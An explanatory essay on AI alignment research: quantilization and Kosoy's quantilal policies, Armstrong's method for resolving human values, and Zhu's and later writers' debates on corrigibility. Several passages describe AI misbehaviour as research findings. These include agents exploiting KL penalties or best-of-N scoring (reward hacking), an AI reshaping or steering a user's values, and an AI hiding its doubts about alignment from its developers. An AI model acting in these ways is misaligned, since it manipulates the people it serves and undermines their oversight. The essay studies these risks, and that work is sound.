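Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed quantilization in a 2015 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The designer chooses a base distribution γ, where γ(a) is the probability that ordinary behaviour produces action a. It might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their combined probability is q, and picks among those at random in proportion to γ. Each action it keeps then has probability

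p(a) = γ(a)/q,

and each action it discards has probability zero. (An action that straddles the cutoff counts in part.)

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which may be anything from zero upwards. No action has become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

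Suppose ordinary behaviour is catastrophic once in 1,000 times. An agent that samples from the best tenth of actions (q = 0.1) causes a catastrophe at most 10 times as often, or once in 100. It reaches that limit if every catastrophic action scores well enough to be in the best tenth. A maximiser takes a catastrophic action every time if that action has the highest score. The limit rises as q shrinks. It is one in 10 for the best hundredth, and sampling from the best thousandth gives no guaranteed protection.

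Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on harm does better by the agent's utility function. If an agent may make no action more than 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, it gains most by making the best actions 10 times as likely, starting with the very best, until the probabilities add up to 1. This is quantilizing. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, adds that plain imitation is quantilizing with q = 1, and that ordinary maximisation has no comparable guarantee.

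An agent content with a good result might still build a maximiser to get it. A quantilizer probably won't, as long as building one is very unlikely under the base distribution. It also does well on Garrabrant's test for scaling up, because the bound holds however cleverly the agent ranks its options.

### Kosoy's version for many steps

Taylor's own paper showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that samples from the best tenth of actions at each of six steps can make one particular sequence of six actions a million times as likely as it would ordinarily be. If the harm comes from the combination, as when six normal-looking transfers empty a company's account, limiting each step gives little protection. The agent could instead quantilize over whole plans, but then a single factor of 10 has to cover all the decisions in the plan. Spread evenly over 100 independent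 decisions, it lets the agent make its preferred action only about 2.3% more likely each time.

Taylor had already treated a series of independent games whose harms add up. Kosoy's entry extends this to a finite Markov decision process (MDP), a model with finitely many states and actions, a reward for each state, and fixed probabilities of moving between states. In an MDP, early actions affect which situations the agent meets later. Kosoy assumes that each state may also carry an unknown penalty, and that the average penalty under a trusted reference policy σ is at most η. The agent then looks for the policy that does best when the penalties are the worst that this assumption allows.

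Let Zπ(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s, counting earlier moments more heavily. The adversary does most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state whose share has grown most compared with the reference. Kosoy proved that the best policy, which she calls quantilal, is therefore the one that maximises

Σ Zπ(s)R(s) − η · max [Zπ(s)/Zσ(s)],

where R(s) is the reward and the maximum runs over all states. The first term is the average reward. The second is the largest average penalty that the policy could incur, which is η for the reference policy itself.

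For example, a delivery robot's ordinary policy earns an average reward of 0.40 and spends 1% of its time crossing a railway line. A faster policy earns 0.55 but spends 10% of its time there, a tenfold increase and the largest proportional increase for any state. If η is 0.02, the ordinary policy guarantees 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, and the faster one guarantees 0.55 − (10 × 0.02) = 0.35. If ordinary deliveries could hide half as much harm, η would be 0.01 and the faster policy would win by 0.45 to 0.39. A policy that visits any state the ordinary policy never visits has an infinite penalty.

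The rest of the entry shows that this problem behaves much like ordinary planning. To do as well as possible, the agent needs only the current state and the time, not its history. If the weight on future rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step, it doesn't need the time either. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal one may have to choose at random. It also no longer amounts to sampling from a top fraction, because the agent can't reach every division of its time between states. Kosoy gave a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. The algorithm finds the guaranteed value exactly and a policy as close to the best as one likes.

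Kosoy (2018) removed the approximation in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* on 12 April, four days before the results. The method solves for the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. These shares must add up to 1 and be consistent with how the world moves from state to state. For every state s, the guaranteed value cannot exceed the average reward minus η times Zπ(s)/Zσ(s). These conditions are all linear in the shares, so a standard linear program solves the problem exactly, and the shares then determine the policy.

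These results assume that the agent already knows its world and can see what state it is in. They also treat harm as a property of individual states. The example of the emptied bank account fits only if the model's states record how much money has gone, and a realistic model with that much detail would be enormous. Kosoy listed learning an unknown MDP and handling partly hidden states as future work.

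### Where the ordinary behaviour comes from

The main objection to both versions is that the guarantee depends on how safe ordinary behaviour is to begin with. If ordinary behaviour is catastrophic once in 20 times, the best tenth may be catastrophic half the time. Hard tasks make this worse. If one ordinary attempt in a million succeeds, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably. To keep the risk below 1%, ordinary behaviour must then be catastrophic less than once in 100 million times, a rate too low for anyone to measure by watching people.

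In practice the base would probably be a model trained to imitate people. Developers of language models already do something similar when they train a model for reward while penalising its KL divergence, a measure of how far its behaviour departs from that of a base model trained to predict text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify another difficulty in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, where they argue that such a penalty is unreliable when the base is a Bayesian imitator, one that weighs every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave. Hutter, who shared the first prize, is one of the paper's four authors.

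For any hypothesis about the people being imitated, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event occurs and maximises reward from then on. The imitator gives simpler hypotheses more weight, but "maximise reward after this event" adds little to a hypothesis's length. If it adds 20 bits, the second hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can then wait for the event and follow the reward-maximising policy while diverging from the imitator by about 20 bits over its whole life, even if the people would never have behaved that way. More data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

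They call quantilization closely related, and the same arithmetic shows how far it helps. An agent that picks from the best tenth of possible lifetimes of behaviour can diverge from the imitator by at most 3.3 bits. It would therefore follow a policy to which the imitator gives a weight of one in a million in at most one lifetime in 100,000. That is much better than a loose penalty, but the limit depends on the imitator's uncertainty about the people it imitates, who never followed that policy at all. The limit also disappears if q, the fraction of lifetimes the agent picks from, is as small as one in a million.

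Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with such a penalty. The base model still gave some probability to simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and concede that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. Garrabrant's worry about scaling down was that a weak predictor of people would make errors, but the theorem is more troubling because it applies even to an ideal predictor.

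Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. They could not test it, because the ideal version needs too much computation. Kosoy had planned something similar in her entry. She proposed combining quantilization with delegative reinforcement learning, her earlier framework in which an agent can hand decisions to an advisor. The advisor would replace the reference policy.

### Relatives of quantilization in 2025 and 2026

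Quantilization has remained mostly theoretical, according to LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, last edited in December 2024. Best-of-N sampling is a practical relative in which a model produces N answers and a scoring system keeps the best one. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, recommends it as simpler and almost as good. Best-of-N sampling has the same kind of bound, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the N drawn, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely. With ten answers, a catastrophe rate of one in 1,000 again rises to at most one in 100.

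*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses best-of-N sampling and the reward hacking it can cause. Its mathematical model assumes that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. Even with a perfect judge, quality then rises slowly with extra samples, at roughly the square root of 2 log N standard deviations. The best of 10 answers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Taking a hundred times as many samples therefore roughly doubles the benefit but makes the bound on harm a hundred times looser. This is a good argument for mild selection, but the paper itself proposes pessimism, which lowers an answer's score where the scoring may be unreliable.

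*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) addresses the dependence on a single base. Its algorithm draws answers from several models and favours answers that have a reasonable probability even under the models least likely to give them. If it rejects too many in a row, it returns nothing. The risk stays comparable with that of the safest few models in the group, and the user doesn't need to know which models those are. The algorithm would not filter out a flaw that all the models share.

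These methods resemble Kosoy's entry but don't build on it. When Cohen and colleagues trace the development of quantilization, they mention Taylor, Everitt and Carey but not Kosoy.

### What Garrabrant and Kosoy did next

Garrabrant's next prize-winning work, *Embedded Agency* with Abram Demski, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Knowledge is Freedom* had already considered such an agent in discussing what an agent can know about its own action. *Embedded Agency* also discusses parts of an agent that work against the whole, a problem in which relative scale matters. The clearest descendant of the 2018 posts is *Cartesian Frames*, a mathematical framework for agents and their choices that Garrabrant presented in October 2020. In it, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of taking one when the fact holds and the other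 when it doesn't. This definition is nearly the same as the one in the 2018 post that received the fewest votes from readers.

In her learning-theoretic agenda, which won the third round, Kosoy seeks mathematical guarantees for agents that learn about their world and about what people want. Her later essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers agents that cannot see their reward. For example, a donor in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa never sees the life saved, though someone could check. Kosoy proved that if some experiment can reveal the reward, there is a limit to how much such an agent loses while learning, compared with one that knew its environment from the start. The proof assumes that no mistake is irreversible. Kosoy suggests relaxing this assumption by having the agent delegate to an advisor, and does not use quantilization.

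The agenda has since moved towards infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world. Such an agent plans for the worst case that its hypotheses allow, much as the quantilal policy is designed for the worst penalties. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published bounds on how much learners of this kind can lose, but the work remains theoretical.

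## Third and fifth prizes: Armstrong and Zhu on unsettled human values

Quantilization limits the damage a wrong utility function can do. Armstrong, who won third prize, wanted to build the right utility function for a real person, whose wants conflict, change with mood and the wording of a question, and often don't exist yet. Zhu, who won fifth, instead considered an AI that relies on people's approval at each step.

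### What Armstrong set out to do

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong proposed that an AI should turn the inconsistent evidence about one person's preferences into a single consistent reward function. He called this resolving values completely. He left aside conflicts between different people, which he thought were easier.

Armstrong deliberately lowered the standard with the word "adequately". He thought earlier attempts had been too elegant. Hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering, gives a complete answer but leaves out much of what people care about. The many papers on the trolley problem examine a tiny part of human values thoroughly. An adequate resolution must not lead to disaster by the person's current values, and any strong value must strongly influence the result unless the person's other values strongly oppose it.

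He names four difficulties with human values. They can be contradictory, as when someone wants both to eat bacon and to stay slim. They can be underdefined, as when someone has never considered a question. They change over time, and they can be manipulated, since whoever describes a new choice can often determine what people think of it.

### The procedure, with an example

The AI starts with statements the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon". It gives each value v a weight w(v) from 0 to 100 for how strongly the person holds it. It also estimates an endorsement θ(v, R) from −1 to 1, which measures how far v approves or disapproves of a reward R. Each reward then counts in the final reward function with the coefficient

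max(0, Σ w(v) · θ(v, R)),

where the sum runs over all the values.

The bacon example is Armstrong's, but the weights here are invented to show the arithmetic. Always eating bacon earns 1 unit of bacon reward and 0 of slimness reward, while never eating it earns 0 of bacon reward and 1 of slimness reward. The person likes bacon (weight 60) and wants to keep slim (weight 50), but also half-believes "I'm not worried about my weight" (weight 20), which counts fully against the slimness reward. Slimness therefore has a weight of 50 − 20 = 30, so always eating bacon scores 60 and never eating it scores 30.

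The floor is zero because not caring about slimness is different from wanting to be fat. If the person's lack of worry had carried a weight of 70, slimness would have counted for zero rather than −20.

Armstrong then adds liposuction, which in his model costs nothing and lets the person have both rewards, for a score of 90. The person has never thought about it, so "I want to avoid liposuction" starts with a weight of 0. The AI predicts that a description beginning "lazy people can cheat by..." would raise that weight to 80, while one beginning "efficient people can optimise by..." would leave it at 0. An AI free to choose the description would choose the second and score 90.

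To prevent this, Armstrong replaces the current weight with an expected future one:

W(v) = E[average of w(v) over future time].

The expectation covers only futures in which the person has formed a view on the matter "naturally", without undue influence from the AI. Later views count for less, and at the rate he suggests, a view held just under two years from now counts half as much as one held today. If the two descriptions are equally likely, the weight against liposuction is 40. Bacon with liposuction then scores 90 − 40 = 50, so plain bacon wins with 60.

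Armstrong next considers meta-values, which are values about other values. For example, "All human enhancements are fine" counts against the wish to avoid liposuction. Meta-values can refer to one another in a circle, so he puts all the values in some order, lets each one adjust only those after it, and averages the results over every possible order. Suppose the enhancement value has a weight of 30 and counts fully against the wish to avoid liposuction. In half of the orders, it comes before that wish and cuts the wish's weight from 40 to 10. In the other half, the weight stays at 40. The average is 25, so liposuction now scores 90 − 25 = 65 and wins.

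In the last step, the person's values may also endorse other procedures for combining values. The AI then takes a weighted sum of the reward functions those procedures produce. Armstrong doubted that many people have strong views on such procedures.

### Where the procedure is incomplete

Using expected weights also helps when someone's values rest on mistaken beliefs. Someone may want to be slim only because they think it will make them happier. If the AI predicts that they would become slim and find themselves no happier, it lowers the weight on slimness and raises the weight on happiness. Or someone may approve of eating pigs and disapprove of liposuction because they think humans have souls and pigs don't. Without that belief, they might give up pork, accept liposuction, or keep both attitudes and call them traditional, and the AI has to predict which. Armstrong would even include futures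 in which the person works through philosophical thought experiments, though he warned that relying heavily on philosophy could lose important parts of what people value.

All of this depends on which futures count as natural, a definition Armstrong called vitally important but left open. In the example, if only a quarter of the permitted futures contain the "lazy" description, the weight against liposuction is 20 and the operation is favored even before meta-values are applied. The result therefore depends on how undue influence is defined. The method also doesn't guarantee the first condition for adequacy, because a weighted sum can still sacrifice one value entirely to a heavier one.

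Armstrong himself discussed two further problems. First, suppose a value will end up with a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The AI uses the average, 5, which will be wrong either way. If the person also wants to agree with the AI about their values, the AI has a reason to push them towards 5. Second, some people don't like being told what to do, and would reject on principle any reward function an AI computed for them.

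In the comments on *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, one reader gave up partway because the post presented formal choices without explaining what they were for. Armstrong promised to rework it, but said that not all of his choices had deep justifications. Another reader imagined a man, John, who picks at random between sleeping, collecting flowers and killing cats, and asked whether the AI would realise that John has no values. Armstrong answered that without assumptions one can say nothing about the values of an irrational agent, and that an AI with ordinary human assumptions would probably treat John as a "crazy basic human".

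### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

His answer rests on a theorem from Armstrong and Mindermann's 2017 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. Any such pair that produces the observed policy is an account of the person.

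Consider someone who eats bacon on Saturdays and salad on every other day. Three accounts fit perfectly.

| Account | How the person plans | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | Takes the most rewarding action | 1 point for whatever they in fact do, 0 for anything else |
| Perverse planner | Takes the least rewarding action | −1 point for whatever they in fact do, 0 for anything else |
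| Planner that ignores reward | Eats bacon on Saturdays and salad otherwise, whatever the reward | Nothing, since every action earns 0 |

An AI that believed the first account would help the person carry on as they are. One that believed the second would try to make them do anything else, and one that believed the third would have no reason to do anything. The AI cannot find out which account is right by observing the person further, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

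Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and others about corrupted rewards to show how large the loss could be. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function by which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would. The AI can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with some planner.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's behaviour, so no account of a person can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each account in the table is that description plus a few lines of code, so all three are among the simplest.

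A believable account seems to need more. In one experiment, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. The account has to separate this bias from their real preferences, specify how strong it is, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person.

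A second result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the reward function in the believable account, and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely changes the program's length. An AI that prefers simple explanations therefore could not reliably infer whether someone loves bacon or hates it, even if the true explanation were very simple. The proof holds for any reasonable programming language, though "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

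*Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the same point by arguing that finding someone's biases and preferences takes more information than their policy contains. A commenter objected that human behaviour contains a great deal of information. It does, but the claim that people always do exactly what they want explains all of that behaviour and is simpler than any account that includes biases.

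### Assumptions that would help

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. As examples, Armstrong wrote in the discussion of his prize post that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a preference, and thinks people are less rational when drunk. In the bacon example, the AI also needs such an assumption to treat shame after a meal as evidence of wanting to be slim.

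Another kind of assumption concerns how the person thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob plays very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money, and call because she judges from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and call because his confidence suggests that he holds the unlikely pair. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer who could look inside her decision procedure could tell which one she has, but only if the parts of her mind mean what the observer takes them to mean.

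The theorem rules out learning what people want from their behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone. Asking people doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and trusting those answers is a normative assumption. That assumption is fairly good in many cases, so the result leaves room for practical work.

### Armstrong's agenda and company

Armstrong and Mindermann presented their paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2018. In June 2019 Armstrong expanded the prize post into a research agenda. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the agenda leaves most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI, while people supply the assumptions, definitions and method for combining the results.

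The basic unit is now a partial preference, a simple judgement that A is better than B within the mental model the person was using at the time. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, by a sympathetic critic, describes an AI that sorts partial preferences into levels, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones. The AI then combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level. This method replaces the average over every possible order and resembles a suggestion a reader had made under the prize post.

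Armstrong later turned to what happens when the concepts in a reward function stop fitting the world, which he called model splintering in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview. His example was the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. When they abandoned it, they had to carry the old results over to a new framework. Concept extrapolation tries to do the same for goals. The bacon example already contained a small case of splintering, since slimness usually goes with healthy habits but liposuction can produce it without them. Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to develop the approach.

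### Zhu's assistant and his messiah

An AI that acts on inferred values may also change the person who holds them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show how the AI could rate this above leaving the person alone. In their example, leaving the person alone is worth 10 by their present values. Giving them a new desire that is easy to satisfy is worth 1,000 by the new values and 9 by the old ones. If the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the new values are what the person truly wants in that situation, the change is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 18.9, which is more than 10. Zhu worried that a gentler process could also change people's values, without anyone objecting at any stage.

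*Reframing misaligned AGI's* was almost certainly one of Zhu's winning posts, since Mowshowitz and Slepnev link to it in their announcement. It compares an AI trained on human approval to a personal assistant who is trying hard to help. The assistant comes from a different culture, has no innate sense of pain or love, learned about human values from Wikipedia, and could easily overpower their employer. They may completely misunderstand an instruction while thinking their interpretation is obvious.

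One reader replied that this makes the problem look like ignorance, which a smarter assistant would overcome. An AI with a bad goal, the reader said, would understand people perfectly and still not help them. Zhu agreed about such an AI but said he meant only systems trying to learn what people want, which he thought might not be, in Garrabrant's terms, robust to scaling down. A LessWrong moderator featured the post but worried that easy analogies could dominate a field where most writing is hard to read.

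Zhu's most disputed argument appeared in a post on 1 April 2018, the last day of the round. It is less certain that the judges counted this post towards the award. The post concerns corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct, redirect or switch it off, and to help them do so. Zhu compared a corrigible superintelligence to a messiah who listens to criticism, openly tries to help, and never has to force anyone, because his followers want to do as he suggests.

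In his story, such an AI rescues the world from collapse, cures diseases and lets people move into a virtual world, which they ask it to make awesome. A few years later they have all decided to spend eternity in blissful tranquillity. The last moral philosopher on Earth asks about wild animals that are still suffering. The AI admits that the others would have wanted to help if they had thought about it, but they never did, and now they would strongly disapprove of any interruption. People approved of every step, though their earlier selves might have been horrified by the result.

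Zhu concluded that corrigibility is safe only if the people and the AI together have enough metaphilosophical competence, by which he meant the ability to reason soundly about values and other philosophical questions and to notice when that reasoning goes wrong. A reader pointed out that the term normally means something narrower, an understanding of how philosophy works. Zhu accepted that he was combining this with rationality and skill at philosophy, because he suspected that enough of any one of them brings the others. The reader doubted this, because someone could work out what rational action is and have no motivation to act that way.

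### The objections and Zhu's concessions

One commenter thought the story had little to do with AI, because a civilisation could make the same mistake by inventing new technologies one at a time. The commenter added that the people in the story had far more time and intelligence than anyone today. Zhu largely accepted the comparison, but thought AI could make one group so powerful that it no longer had to listen to reasonable people.

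Others disputed the word "corrigible". One wrote that an AI shaping its behaviour to have some effect on its user is practically the central case corrigibility should exclude. Another gave a harder example, in which a user asks for help to survive and the AI converts him to a religion because churches provide support. Its overseer regards this as education. The AI was trying to help, but the user may well have been manipulated, and the commenter preferred to call this a failure of corrigibility. A third held that if people ask for something harmful and get it, the AI has done as they told it and the error is theirs.

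Zhu had also claimed that an AI trained on approval would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. A commenter answered that such an AI picks the action people would approve of when they see it now, not the one that will cause approval later, so it has no incentive to change anyone. Zhu withdrew the claim but still expected the AI to influence people in some undesirable direction, because a long series of suggestions, each one welcome, can lead people almost anywhere.

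The commenter was right about the incentive, but Zhu's conclusion doesn't depend on it. At each step, approval comes from a person whom the earlier steps have already shaped. Nobody compares the final outcome with what the original person would have accepted, so people's values can change a lot even if the AI never aims to change them. Armstrong had left open which changes in a person's values count as natural, and an approval-seeking AI never has to answer that question.

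Zhu also conceded that a corrigible superintelligence would probably improve human life and avoid killing everyone, but he feared a future that wasted most of its moral potential. After a commenter suggested quantilization and other limits on the AI's power, he said such throttling was more viable than he had thought. He decided that with an AI restricted to narrow domains, the outcome would depend mostly on its operator's competence. But for a broadly superhuman AI, he could still imagine only one robust protection, a formal guarantee of its metaphilosophical competence.

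That belief explains his interest in MIRI's mathematical work. In *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu interpreted this work as an effort to specify such competence formally, rather than to build parts for an AI. The reader who had questioned his terminology thought MIRI could solve every problem on its list and still not know how to make an AI good at philosophy. In July 2018 Zhu published an FAQ on Christiano's research agenda, which relies heavily on corrigibility.

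### Corrigibility in 2025 and 2026

The best-known current proponent is Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI. In *AI corrigibility debate*, a late 2025 transcript of his exchange with Jeremy Gillen, the host says Harms sees corrigibility as the most plausible way to reach superintelligence without people losing control and dying. Harms wants corrigibility to be the AI's only goal, and he hopes a mostly corrigible system would help people fix its remaining flaws. He doesn't claim this is enough for a good future. He treats misuse by the people in charge as a separate danger, calls his own plan extremely dangerous, and would rather slow the development of more capable AI.

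*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, from December 2025, extends Zhu's worry. Developers who train an AI to be certain that it should align with humans may also train it to suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on this. The AI might instead notice that the certainty is unjustified and hide what it thinks. The post describes a similar conflict between corrigibility and competence at strategy or philosophy, because humans are not very good at either. If that is right, Zhu's two requirements conflict, because an AI that reasons better about values has less reason to defer to people who reason badly.

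*Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* closely resembles the messiah story. Its AI does exactly what a human leader tells it, but controls what the leader hears and therefore what the leader asks for. On this view, recommendation algorithms already do something similar when they shape the preferences they serve. Harms could reply, as Zhu's commenters did, that an AI which steers its user isn't corrigible. That would settle what "corrigible" means, but developers would still need a way to tell steering from honest advice.
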